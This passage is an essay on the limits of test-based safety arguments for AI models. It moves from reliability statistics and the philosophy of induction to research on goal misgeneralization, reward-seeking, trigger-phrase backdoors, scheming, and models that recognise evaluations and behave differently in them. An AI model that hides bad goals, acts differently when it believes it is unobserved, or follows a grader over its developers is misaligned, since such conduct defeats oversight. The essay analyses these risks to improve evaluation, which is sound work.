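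Still, a prompt costs much less than a mile of driving, so a developer can run a very large number of tests. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observed that once computers could simulate enormous numbers of demands on conventional software, the number of tests mattered less, and doubts about the test equipment and the means of judging failures mattered more. They also corrected readers who had credited them with a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, explaining that the limit depends on the system and on the evidence people can collect about it.

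### Starting from prior confidence

Before a car goes on the road, people know more about it than its mileage. Bayesian statistics lets an assessor combine the mileage with her prior beliefs, but the standard method requires her to assign a probability to every possible failure rate. Few people have beliefs that detailed, so assessors pick a convenient mathematical curve. When the tests contain no failures, the conclusion can depend heavily on the parts of the curve they made up.

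In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor states only the prior beliefs she can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that this car is at least a hundred times safer than a human driver". Many prior distributions fit that statement, and the method uses whichever gives the least favourable answer.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues reworked the driving example this way in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020). In the least favourable case, the assessor's 10% of doubt falls on a car only just more dangerous than a human driver, because testing takes longest to expose that kind of unsafe car. Her odds that the car is safe enough start at 9 to 1, and she needs 19 to 1 for 95% confidence. A car as dangerous as a human driver has about a 47% chance of covering 69 million miles without a death, while a car a hundred times safer has about a 99% chance. Driving that far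 without a death therefore roughly doubles her odds, which is enough. If she starts with only 10% confidence, she needs 476 million miles, well above Kalra and Paddock's 275 million.

The difference between 69 million and 476 million miles comes entirely from what the assessor believed before the test. Littlewood and Strigini describe a more extreme case. An observer who wants even odds that a program will run for a million hours without failing, but tests it for only a thousand, essentially has to believe the conclusion from the start. This comes close to begging the question. The argument avoids the charge only if the prior belief has independent support, for example if engineers have verified a simple backup system that stops the car safely.

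Zhao and colleagues also calculate how much more testing is needed if the assessor doubts that test conditions match conditions of use. Suppose the car with 90% prior confidence has driven its 69 million clean miles in one city, and the company wants to move it to another. If the assessor is certain that the car will be no more dangerous there, it needs no further testing. If she is 99% sure, it must drive another 19 million clean miles, and if she is 80% sure, another 170 million.

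At 80%, once the car's record in the first city is long enough, every further clean mile there increases the number of miles it must drive in the second. Zhao and colleagues call this the "too good to be true" case. An extraordinarily good record makes it more likely that the car is almost perfectly safe in the first city, and the assessor's worst case combines that possibility with an unsafe second city. A flawless test record for an AI model is open to a similar suspicion, especially if the model may behave differently when it recognises a test.

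The 99% needs a justification. Earlier, a developer argued that the tests of its last six models had been a good guide to their behaviour in use. Littlewood and Strigini give a formula for this kind of track record. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no opinion about it beforehand, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). Six successes out of six give 7/8, or 87.5%, and reaching 99% would take 98. Littlewood and Strigini think even this is probably optimistic, because it assumes that the new product resembles the old ones, and nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.

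Later work has applied the method to other assumptions. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, show how an assessor can include her doubts about whether the tests are statistically independent in the calculation. Salako and Muhammad (2026), in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, warn that an assessor who tries to use a car's log conservatively may still reach a dangerously optimistic conclusion if the log records that the safety monitor failed, but not whether the monitor missed a danger or raised a false alarm.

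With conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor must state assumptions that the 3/n bound leaves unstated, and can see how much each one affects the result. She still has to find support for the numbers she uses.

### Bounds for language models

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck and colleagues, 2026) applies a close relative of the 3/n bound to a single prompt. A language model chooses its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce many different responses. If the testers keep the prompt and settings fixed, the program draws each response independently from the same distribution. The sameness assumption is then true by construction, as long as users send exactly the same prompt with the same settings. In one example, the researchers saw no harmful responses at one level of randomness and four at a higher one.

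Their main contribution is a lower bound on the chance of harm. A search program looks for harmful responses and adds up the probabilities that the model gives them. The total chance of harm can't be lower than this sum, however the program chose where to look. As with Popper's swans, the search can show that harm is possible but can't rule it out.

A safety case needs to cover many prompts. *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) describes a test with 90 prompts and 9,000 responses per model. The researchers multiply the average failure rate by the expected number of queries to estimate how many incidents a deployment would produce. This works only if users' prompts cause failures as often, on average, as those 90 do. The estimate also depends on what counts as a failure. The narrowest definition covers only harmful responses, while a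 wider one includes every failure to refuse. One model, Gemma, failed to refuse 14% of the time.

Repeating each prompt a hundred times provides much more evidence about that prompt than about others. Even if all 9,000 responses had been without a failure, and the 90 prompts were a random sample of what users ask, the upper bound on the share of prompts that reliably cause failures would be about 3%.

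*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) defines reliability by the operational profile, as engineers do for other software. It argues that a benchmark therefore cannot measure reliability for users whose questions differ from the benchmark's. A company selling a model cares about its reliability on every subject, while someone using it to write Python cares only about Python. Littlewood and Strigini called it a truism in 1993 that the same operating system is much more reliable at some sites than at others. A 2026 paper applies the idea to language models in its title, *Reliability is a user-specific property of large language models*.

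### De Finetti's defence

The best philosophical defence of treating tests and uses alike comes from the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti (1906–1985). He held that a probability is one person's degree of belief, and that a person's degrees of belief need only be consistent with one another. So a developer doesn't need to claim that the model has a fixed, unknown failure rate. She only has to judge that the order in which successes and failures occur, across tests and uses, doesn't affect their probability.

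She regards a series of results as exchangeable if she thinks the probability of any particular series depends on how many failures it contains and not on where they occur. "Pass, pass, fail" is then as likely as "fail, pass, pass". De Finetti proved in the 1930s that anyone who judges an indefinitely long series exchangeable must, to be consistent, assign probabilities as though there were a fixed failure rate p that she was uncertain about. Her probability for a particular series of n results with k failures is the average of pᵏ(1 − p)ⁿ⁻ᵏ over the values of p, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. Unless she was already certain of p, each pass makes her expect fewer failures.

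On this account, the developer can answer Hume that she expects the future to resemble the past because, given her own judgement about order, it would be inconsistent not to. Howson (2000) defends a similar view in *Hume's Problem*. He argues that Hume was right, and that sound inductive reasoning always needs at least one inductive assumption that gives some possibilities more weight than others. The laws of probability show what follows from that assumption, but they don't justify it.

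Popper's regress does not apply to de Finetti, who never claims that a principle of induction is true, or even probable. But this also means that a judgement of exchangeability commits only the person who makes it. A reviewer who thinks that order matters is just as consistent as the developer, and the proof gives her no reason to change her mind.

She may also have good reasons to think that order matters. In a safety case, the series consists of the tests followed by the uses. If the series is exchangeable, 10,000 clean results followed by ten failures are as likely as the same results with the failures first. But a developer whose model failed its first ten tests would retrain it and test it again, perhaps on the same questions. Retraining removes failures from the beginning of the series, but no similar process removes them from the end before release. When software like Sizewell's fails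 a test, engineers correct it and restart the count. An AI developer could do the same, with new questions each time.

De Finetti later allowed for partial exchangeability, in which order doesn't matter within each kind of case but the kinds may differ. A reviewer could treat conversations in English as one series and conversations in Welsh as another. How much she learns about the Welsh conversations from the English ones then depends on how closely she already thought the two were connected. The two-city assessor's answer depended on the same kind of prior belief, and it ranged from no extra miles to 170 million.

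A developer can give a sceptical reviewer a reason to share the judgement by choosing tests at random. Suppose it randomly picks 10,000 of last month's conversations with its current model and checks them for failures. Only chance determined which conversations it checked, so the reviewer has no reason to expect the rest to be worse. This support doesn't depend on trusting the model, but it covers only last month's conversations.

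Extending the result to next month requires further assuming that people will keep asking similar things, and there may be plenty of ordinary evidence for that. Extending it to a new model is harder. The developer can replay the old messages, but users wrote them in reply to the old model and might have answered the new one differently. A more capable model will also attract new uses. Forecasting behaviour too rare to appear in 10,000 conversations would need a separate method.

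### Where the argument becomes circular

The mathematics behind the 3/n bound does not beg the question, because it shows only that the bound holds if tests and uses are independent draws from the same distribution and the testers catch every failure. A developer who states those conditions next to the result, as IEC 61508 does, is assuming them openly.

The developer begs the question if it uses the clean record to support the sameness assumption. It might write, "In 10,000 tests we never found a kind of input that the model handles badly, so we can ignore inputs of other kinds." But the tests contain only the kinds that somebody thought of, so this reasoning assumes that the untested kinds resemble the tested ones.

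A very large number of tests can make the same mistake harder to see. Going from ten thousand clean tests to ten million lowers the bound from 0.03% to 0.00003%. The lower bound is much stronger evidence that the model is safe to release for inputs like those in the tests, but it is no evidence about how many deployment inputs will be different.

Counting tests is more reliable for criticising a claim than for supporting one. Strigini agrees that assumptions of an unchanging system in an unchanging environment are "normally wrong", but he still finds it useful to calculate what would follow if they held. If a company's only evidence for a failure rate below one in a million is 10,000 tests without a failure, a reviewer can grant that the tests match real use perfectly and still show that the company needs about three hundred times as many.

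## Arguing from what kind of behaviour training tends to produce

The number of tests a model passes puts no upper limit on how often it fails on kinds of input that nobody tested. To set a limit, a developer has to make some claim about the model itself, usually that training does not produce arbitrary behaviour. If a model refused ten thousand English requests for help with poisons, it has probably learned to refuse such requests in any language, including Welsh.

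The argument has four steps:

(1) Many different rules would have produced the model's record.

(2) Training favours the simplest of these rules.

(3) The simplest rule that fits the record is the one the developer intended.

(4) So the model probably follows the intended rule, on new inputs as well as old ones.

A "rule" here is an account of how the model would respond to every possible input. The model need not store it as a sentence.

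A 2019 experiment by Guillermo Valle-Pérez and colleagues gives some support to step 2. They repeatedly set the weights of a small neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) at random and recorded which function it computed. The network had seven yes-or-no inputs, so there were 2¹²⁸ possible functions, more than 10³⁸. A few very simple functions came up again and again. If all the functions had been equally likely, the researchers would almost never have seen the same one twice.

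But a developer may think steps 2 and 3 need no experiments, because simple rules are obviously more likely. That would be a small-scale version of what Popper called apriorism.

### BonJour's a priori defence

The American philosopher Laurence BonJour defended induction in general this way in *In Defense of Pure Reason* (1998). Suppose people have observed many ravens, in different places and conditions, and the proportion that are black has settled at a steady figure. BonJour thinks reason alone shows that this steadiness very probably has some explanation other than chance. He thinks it also shows that, as long as observing ravens does not affect their colour, the most likely explanation is an objective regularity that the observed proportion reflects. In his view, such a regularity is more than a pattern in past events and has a built-in tendency to persist, since otherwise it would not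 explain anything.

BonJour's argument is more modest than Kant's deduction, because he claims only that certain conclusions are probable. Popper's question about probability still applies, though. A critic can ask how anyone could know, without looking at the world, which explanations tend to be true. A regularity that held until yesterday and then stopped would explain the same observations of ravens. BonJour can answer that the stopping would itself need an explanation, which makes this hypothesis more complicated and less likely.

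### Grue

Nelson Goodman showed in the 1950s why "more complicated" is hard to define. Call something "grue" if it is green and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. Someone who extrapolates "green" expects emeralds dug up in 2031 to be green, while someone who extrapolates "grue" from the same evidence expects them to be blue.

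One complaint is that "grue" is an artificial word with a date hidden in it. Goodman replied that this depends on which words one starts with. Something is "bleen" if it is blue and someone examines it before 2030, or if it is green and nobody examines it before then. A person who grew up with "grue" and "bleen" would have to define "green" as "grue if examined before 2030, and otherwise bleen", and would think that *green* was the word with a date hidden in it. Goodman thought that people extrapolate the words they have successfully extrapolated before, which describes what people do but doesn't show that they are right to do it. *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) concludes that even a guarantee that induction works would not tell anyone how to do it, because the past always contains several patterns to extrapolate.

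A model can learn something like grue. One model might always follow its instructions, while another might follow them until someone gives it access to a bank account, and then transfer the money to itself. If no tester gave either model access to a bank account, their test records are identical.

The first rule is shorter in English, but that doesn't show that a particular network can reach it more easily under a particular kind of training, which is what matters. Goodman's puzzle is therefore a less serious problem for a developer than for BonJour, as long as the developer is prepared to find out which rules the network can easily reach.

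### Arvan's argument against testing

Marcus Arvan, a philosopher at the University of Tampa, thinks it is impossible to find out which rule a model has learned. In the Scientific American opinion article *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, he compares a rule of telling humans the truth with a rule of telling them the truth until the model gains power over humanity, at midnight on 1 January 2026, and then lying. Everything observed before that date fits both rules, so he concludes that no research could have distinguished them. The date has passed without any AI gaining such power, but a critic can substitute a later one. No AI has ever had power over humanity, so no test has covered that condition, and Arvan says that safety testing can at best create an illusion that the problem has gone away.

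Arvan is right that the tests don't *entail* an answer. Observations of gravity don't entail that it will continue next year either. He accepts that simpler explanations tend to be correct about nature, but denies that we can assume the same about language models, because their learning algorithms may have complex consequences that nobody intended. That may be so, but it is a factual claim about training and needs evidence as much as the developer's claim does.

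His argument also counts against his own remedy, which is to control AI as societies control people, through police, military and social practices that deter misbehaviour. An AI that has responded to deterrence a thousand times may have learned to respond to it only until a certain date, such as next January.

Arvan makes the better point that a model with bad goals would have a reason to hide them until it could succeed. People can think of a process that would produce a model that behaves well only while it is being checked, whereas nobody can think of a reason why emeralds should turn blue in 2030. Such a model would violate BonJour's proviso that observation must not affect what people observe. So an odd rule deserves attention when training could produce it, not merely when it fits the data.

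### No free lunch

The no-free-lunch theorems, which David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer published in the 1990s, seem to prove that step 2 can't help. Sterkenburg and Grünwald explain them with bowls of oatmeal, each hot or cold, bright or dull, and reeking or not, which makes eight kinds. Someone has tasted six kinds and disliked them all. They could like or dislike each of the other two, which leaves four possibilities. The table compares a learner who expects more of the same with one who expects the reverse.

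| The two untasted bowls | Mistakes if she predicts "both bad" | Mistakes if she predicts "both tasty" |
|---|---|---|
| Both bad | 0 | 2 |
| Only the first tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Only the second tasty | 1 | 1 |
| Both tasty | 2 | 0 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Each learner gets half the bowls wrong on average, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same is true of every other prediction method, and of any number of bowls, as long as some remain untasted. *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020) concludes that there is no a priori basis for preferring one scientist's hypothesis to another's, even if the scientists choose between learning methods in quite different ways.

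The averaging treats the four rows as equally likely, which assumes that six bad bowls are no evidence about the other two. Sterkenburg and Grünwald, following earlier critics, point out that this amounts to assuming a world in which learning is impossible, where all ways of learning unsurprisingly do equally badly. Wolpert replied that users of an algorithm must show that it suits the real world. Sterkenburg and Grünwald think the burden is on him to justify the equal weights.

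A weaker theorem holds without them. Any method that goes straight from data to a conclusion does badly in some situation where another method does well. Every such method therefore has an inductive bias, meaning it favours some rules over others that fit the data just as well.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald propose that many standard learning methods draw conclusions from data together with a set of candidate rules, which the user supplies. Learning theory guarantees that these methods do well relative to that set. Suppose a developer considers only two rules, "always refuse to help with poisons" and "never refuse". A single test in English is enough to decide between them, and therefore to predict what will happen in Welsh. If she adds a third candidate, "refuse only in English", no number of English tests will separate it from the first. The mathematics is sound in both cases, but her choice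 of candidates determines whether she can use it to conclude anything about Welsh.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald admit that the choice needs support, which starts a regress like Popper's. They still see an advantage, because scientists argue over specific assumptions like this one, whereas hardly anyone argues over the uniformity of nature.

Popper made a similar point about learning machines. In a passage quoted in *An exchange with Bruce Nielson*, he imagined a machine that watches steel and copper balls roll out of a pipe and works out the laws of their order. He agreed that it could learn from experience if its builders had adjusted it to the kind of law its small universe obeys. But he denied that anyone could use induction to find out whether conditions were right for the machine's simple inductive rule.

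Unlike Popper's builders, someone training a large neural network never gives it a short list of candidates. The network can represent all three refusal rules and a huge number of others. If anything rules out "refuse only in English", it is the bias of the training process, which researchers have studied experimentally for some years.

### CoinRun

In the best-known early experiment, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021, *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*) trained agents to play CoinRun, a video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. Only the coin earned a reward. During training it was always at the right-hand end, so "get the coin" and "go to the right-hand end" fitted every training level equally well. When the researchers moved the coin, the agents generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the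 level, dodging obstacles as competently as before.

More levels of the same sort would not have helped, since *CoinRun* (2023) reports the same failure after training on 100,000 levels, all with the coin on the right. Langosco and colleagues, however, found a large improvement when they placed the coin at random in just 2% of training levels. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) replicated the failure and found that an agent trained with coins anywhere in the rightmost fifth of the level could then find them anywhere.

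In another experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to find a yellow line in a maze, then offered it a choice between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials. I doubt anyone could have worked out from first principles that it would choose by colour rather than shape.

These were small networks trained only on a game. A language model is trained on a large part of what people have written, and "do what the user asked" may be far easier for it to learn than "get the coin" was for a CoinRun agent. The CoinRun result is still a counterexample to step 3 as a general principle, since "go right" is at least as simple as "get the coin".

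### Rules about the grader

With language models, the rival rule that worries researchers most is "do whatever the grader rewards", where the grader is the automated process that scores a model's answers during training. Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes this reward-seeking from the more familiar reward-hacking, in which a model scores highly by doing things its designers didn't intend. A reward-seeking model might decide against cheating on a programming test because it expects the grader to detect it. The model then does what its designers wanted, but for a different reason.

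Researchers could fix the CoinRun failure by separating the coin from the end of the level during training. The same approach doesn't work against the rule "do what the grader rewards", because every reward in training comes from the grader. This rule fits every possible training record at least as well as the intended rule does, and it fits better wherever the grader makes a mistake.

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, got round this by changing what a model believed about its grader. They trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented memos, articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and company leaders who prefer honesty. For the other, they swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave both copies the same task and compared how often each one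 chose to finish it dishonestly:

gap = (rate when the grader prefers finishing) − (rate when the grader prefers honesty)

The gap should be negative for a model that follows its developers and positive for one that follows the grader. Setting the two authorities against each other matters because, when early trials described only one authority's preferences, models inferred that everyone else wanted the same thing. To check the method, the researchers trained models to please a known authority, and on short Python tasks the method identified the right one each time.

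They applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a training run that included no safety training. In one task, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest and could finish only by breaking the promise. The late version broke it 87% of the time if it had learned that the grader rewards finishing, and 9% if it had learned that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%, so the gap grew from 16 percentage points to 78. Over 14 coding evaluations, o3 also increasingly sided with the grader on trivial matters, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks, while its choices between other authorities changed comparatively little.

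Both sets of documents made the early version break its promise much less often, perhaps because both contained so much about honesty. These versions had no safety training, so the figures don't apply to the o3 that OpenAI released.

The result may not carry over to other models either. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model whose developers published versions from before and after this kind of reinforcement learning. This was one attempt, made during a training course, and it could easily have missed an effect. But if the tendency depends on the details of training, one would expect mixed results.

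### How unrewarded traits spread

Nobody at OpenAI set out to reward o3 for caring about its grader. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains how such a trait could spread anyway, using the Price equation from evolutionary biology. If responses keep their traits from one round of training to the next, the equation reduces to

change in average trait level = Cov(w, s) / w̄

where s is how strongly a response shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies that response's probability, and w̄ is the average of w.

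Suppose half of a model's responses mention the grader, and 70% of those are correct, compared with 50% of the rest. Training multiplies the weight of correct responses by 1.2 and of incorrect ones by 0.8. The total weight of the responses that mention the grader then grows by a factor of 1.08, while that of the others stays the same. Their share rises from 50% to 51.9% in one round. If nothing else changed, it would reach 68% after ten rounds, even though the reward depended only on correctness.

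The researchers first tested the equation on an artificial system small enough for exact calculation. Traits that correlated positively with reward became more common, and those that correlated negatively became rarer. The equation's predictions matched the actual changes very closely. The researchers then tested it on small language models.

A larger project, Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), appeared in December. The paper, by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, sets out a formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more or less common. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work everywhere, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches the same hypothesis from a toy model in which reward-seeking can be very unlikely at the start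 and still become dominant if the training tasks are diverse enough.

CoinRun may therefore not show that variety helps in general. The variety in CoinRun removed a shortcut that worked only in some levels. With a language model, variety may remove dozens of narrow shortcuts but leave the one that works in every environment with a grader. This is still a prediction, and Højmark and colleagues' trend is consistent with it but doesn't isolate variety as the cause.

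### Narrow training with broad effects

Other experiments bear more directly on whether training favours broad rules over narrow ones. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without warning the user. The narrowest rule that fits these examples concerns code. But the model also gave malicious advice and praised the idea of AI ruling over humans, in about 20% of its answers to selected questions unrelated to programming. The original GPT-4o never did so. When the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a security class, the effect largely vanished, so the code alone did not cause it.

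The researchers also trained a version of the model to write insecure code only when a trigger phrase appeared. It gave malicious answers when the phrase was present and hardly ever otherwise. This behaviour is a real counterpart of grue, and a tester who didn't know the phrase would have found almost nothing wrong.

Højmark and colleagues cite further studies in which training on blatant reward-hacking led to misbehaviour on unrelated prompts. Good behaviour can also spread. OpenAI reported in 2026 that rewarding traits such as truthfulness in realistic scenarios improved models on a range of alignment tests. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced the main results on one open model, GPT-OSS-20B, with only 100 steps of training. The improvement was much weaker on other models. They attribute this partly to the quality of their training data and partly to newer models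 having less room to improve.

Models often seem to learn something broader than the examples require, which is roughly what step 2 needs. But this doesn't support step 3, because the broad rule that a model learns from slightly flawed examples may be a bad one.

### Counting arguments for scheming

The argument for expecting the worst has a similar structure. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), the philosopher Joe Carlsmith asked how likely a model is to scheme, meaning to behave well in training as part of a plan to gain power later. One of his reasons for concern was a counting argument. Many different long-term goals would give a model a motive to behave well for now, but its developers want only a narrow range of goals. Since models with any of these goals would score well in training, scheming deserves substantial weight unless there is some reason for training to avoid it. Carlsmith called this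 argument "hazy". He put the overall probability of scheming at about 25%, assuming that developers use standard methods to train a model that pursues goals and understands its own situation.

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope (2024) objected that the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't learn anything. For any set of training examples, the functions that fit them but give nonsense on new inputs vastly outnumber those that fit them and also get new inputs right. Networks generalise anyway, so the number of functions of each kind is a bad guide to which kind training will find. Counting the functions gives each one the same weight, like giving every row of the oatmeal table the same weight.

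Evan Hubinger, who has defended counting arguments, replied that Belrose and Pope should instead count the programs or weight settings that produce each kind of behaviour. Simple functions then count for far more, as in Valle-Pérez's experiment, and the absurd conclusion about generalisation no longer follows. He thinks schemers still do well on this count, because a schemer needs only some long-term goal and enough intelligence to work out how to look good. Belrose and Pope also doubt that a network has anything like a slot for a goal that training fills from a long list.

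Hubinger's reply saves the form of the argument but makes its conclusion depend on how real training weights the alternatives. No one can settle by counting whether "some goal plus a plan to look good" is easier for a network to reach than "do what the user asked". Step 3 has the same weakness. A reviewer who dismisses the case for scheming because it rests on an a priori weighting can't then accept "the simplest rule is the intended one" on the same kind of basis.

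### Measuring the bias

Both sides can resolve this by measuring what the training method tends to produce. A developer could train 40 small models by its usual method, each on examples that fit two rules equally well, and then test them on inputs where the rules give different answers. If 38 of them follow the intended rule, that is evidence about the training method and independent, though possibly weak, support for the generalisation premise. Geodesic's *toy models of initialisation effects on rl dynamics* explores how a model's state before reinforcement learning affects what the training reinforces, and a bias that a developer measures from one starting point may not hold from another.

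The developer would beg the question if it cited the model's good record as evidence that the intended rule is the simple one, because a model that had learned "refuse only in English" would have the same record.

Some inputs will always be missing from such experiments. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, uses "dangerous inputs" for situations where a model could really succeed in going rogue, and the first step of his plan is to make models follow instructions on safe inputs. A developer can approximate the move from safe to dangerous inputs by holding back a category of safe inputs and checking whether good behaviour carries over to it. The developer then has to argue that good behaviour will carry over to dangerous inputs just as easily. Nobody can safely test that on a model with a real chance to take power, so the argument has to rely on a theory of training, or perhaps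 on evidence from inside the model.

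## Alignment tests that a model may recognise as tests

BonJour's defence of induction depended on observation not changing what is observed. A swan, for example, stays the same colour when an ornithologist counts it. An AI model may be different, because if it can tell that someone is testing it, it may behave one way in tests and another way in use. A developer who forgot to test a model in Welsh can add some Welsh questions. But if the model reacts to being tested, adding questions will not show how it behaves in use, because those questions are tests too.

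The difficulty is greatest for alignment tests, which examine what a model chooses to do rather than what it can do. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), Souly, Kirk and colleagues tested whether four advanced models would sabotage safety research while working as coding assistants in an AI lab. They found no confirmed case of sabotage. A model that sabotages work only when confident that the work is real could have the same record if the tests never convinced it.

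Some arithmetic shows why more tests may not help. Suppose such a model mistakes a test for real work with probability u, and sabotages one in ten of the jobs it takes to be real. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is

(1 − u/10)ⁿ

If u is 10%, the chance of passing 300 tests is about 5%, so a clean record would be strong evidence against a model of this kind. If u is zero, the model is certain to pass however many tests there are, so the record is no evidence. The model doesn't have to be good at recognising tests for u to be close to zero. It could behave well whenever it was in doubt, and although it would then miss most of its chances to do harm, one chance might be enough.

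So far this is only a possibility. How seriously to take it depends on how well models recognise tests and whether they behave differently when they do.

### How well models recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's ability to tell, or its tendency to say, that it is being tested. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured the ability in *EvalDetectBench* by showing 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether someone needed the answer or only wanted to measure the model. A transcript's score was the share of questions to which the model answered "test".

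The results are AUROC values. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen test transcript gets a higher score than a randomly chosen transcript of real use. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. The models ranged from 0.76 (Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5) to 0.89 (Claude Opus 4.6). Among the models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, each company's newest scored highest.

Joe Needham and colleagues had built a similar benchmark in 2025, with 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. Their best result was 0.83 overall, and 0.95 on transcripts of a model using tools to carry out a task. They asked every model the same five questions. Li and colleagues chose the questions separately for each model, because they found that questions which suit one model can lower another's score by as much as 0.08.

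They also found that scores depended on which model had written the responses in a transcript. Every model they asked rated Claude Opus 4.5's responses as most like real use. The writer's identity accounted for about 11% of the variation in scores, when it should have accounted for none. Some of what looks like recognising a test may therefore be a reaction to writing style.

Li and colleagues treat their figures as an upper limit on how well models spot tests unprompted, because a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to spot one without being asked. This reasoning holds only if the models answer honestly, which Li and colleagues say nobody has tested. Their transcripts of real use also come from public collections and probably don't match any company's traffic.

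Researchers can examine a model's activations, the numbers it computes as it processes a prompt, instead of asking it whether it recognises a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) used 200 prompts from tests and 200 from real conversations, and found that a simple classifier could tell the two apart using the activations of any of the six models it studied. The classifier could already do this before the models were trained on example answers, and it did better afterwards. But prompts from tests differ from ordinary ones in many ways, and activations could reflect those differences without the model drawing any conclusion from them.

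Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and this reasoning may include a remark that the prompt looks like a test. According to Li and colleagues, Anthropic reported that such remarks rose from 20% to 80% over the training of Claude Sonnet 4.5. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research described a short training run in which the remarks became more common even though his team had removed every example that mentioned being tested. Hobbhahn expects the same to happen to anyone who trains models with modern reinforcement learning.

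It is not very reassuring if a model never mentions being tested, since it can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) adds that questioning the model afterwards doesn't reveal whether it recognised the test while answering. The paper studies a "model organism", a model that researchers train to have a particular trait, with a marker that labels each response.

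### Whether recognition changes what models do

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) distinguishes between a model recognising a test, saying that it has, and acting on that recognition. If a model recognised every test but never acted on it, the recognition would not undermine the premise that its behaviour in tests generalises to deployment.

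The most direct comparison is OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026), which studied how six models, working as agents on long tasks, responded to a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six made the right decision less often in tests than in comparable situations in real use. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the purpose of the test changed the results substantially, in one direction when the stated purpose was correct and in the other when it was incorrect. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly.

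*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) reports that the open model Qwen3-32B complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when its reasoning treated a prompt as a test of its abilities than when it treated the prompt as a test of its limits. So asking only whether a model knows it is being tested may be too crude.

For at least one recent model, though, plainly stating that a task is a test seems to matter. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task with a tempting illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut 34% of the time, but only 7% of the time when an opening line told it that the task belonged to a benchmark of agents' behaviour. The same line lowered the rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. This was a few days' work on a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. Hobbhahn's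 team had found a comparable effect by editing a model's written reasoning. Covert misbehaviour became more common when they removed thoughts about being tested and rarer when they added them.

Hsu and Arnesen's tests made the models look less safe than they were. But this result gives developers little assurance about what a model would do with a rare chance to cause serious harm, because it is an average over fairly ordinary decisions. It also may not hold for the next model, since two versions of Fable released close together reacted very differently to one sentence.

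Developers have tried to make their tests more convincing. In 2026, Anthropic rewrote implausible scenarios in Petri, its automated alignment-testing tool, and added a classifier that checks for realism. Both changes reduced signs of evaluation awareness across ten models. This is progress if fewer models recognised the test, but not if they still recognised it and merely stopped showing it.

### The safe-to-dangerous shift

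Researchers can remove many of the differences between tests and real use, but in 2026 some argued that one will always remain. Testers have to limit the harm that a model they don't yet trust can do, but deployment can't be completely safe because the model has to affect the world to do useful work. The researchers call this difference the safe-to-dangerous shift. A model that could work out whether its actions had real consequences would also know whether it was in a test.

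The shift from testing to deployment matters little when somebody asks a chatbot for a bread recipe, because the model can do little harm and a test can be identical to the real conversation. It matters far more for a model that runs a company's servers. Even that model would have to detect the difference between a test and a real job, which is harder because many real jobs also restrict what it can do.

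A further step in the argument is that nobody can fully check how realistic a test is. To find out whether a measure of realism works, a developer would have to compare its results with the model's behaviour in a real deployment, but the developer wants the measure in order to decide whether to deploy the model at all. Records of earlier models help, as do tests built from past users' conversations, but an earlier model may have been worse at spotting tests and may have done different work. Classifiers that read activations have the same problem, because someone has to confirm that they still work outside the laboratory.

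The researchers did not expect a reliable measure of realism to be easy to develop, because it would solve a large part of the alignment problem. A developer could use it to improve its tests until no model could tell them from real use, and then train away whatever bad behaviour the tests exposed.

### A mock test and a mock deployment

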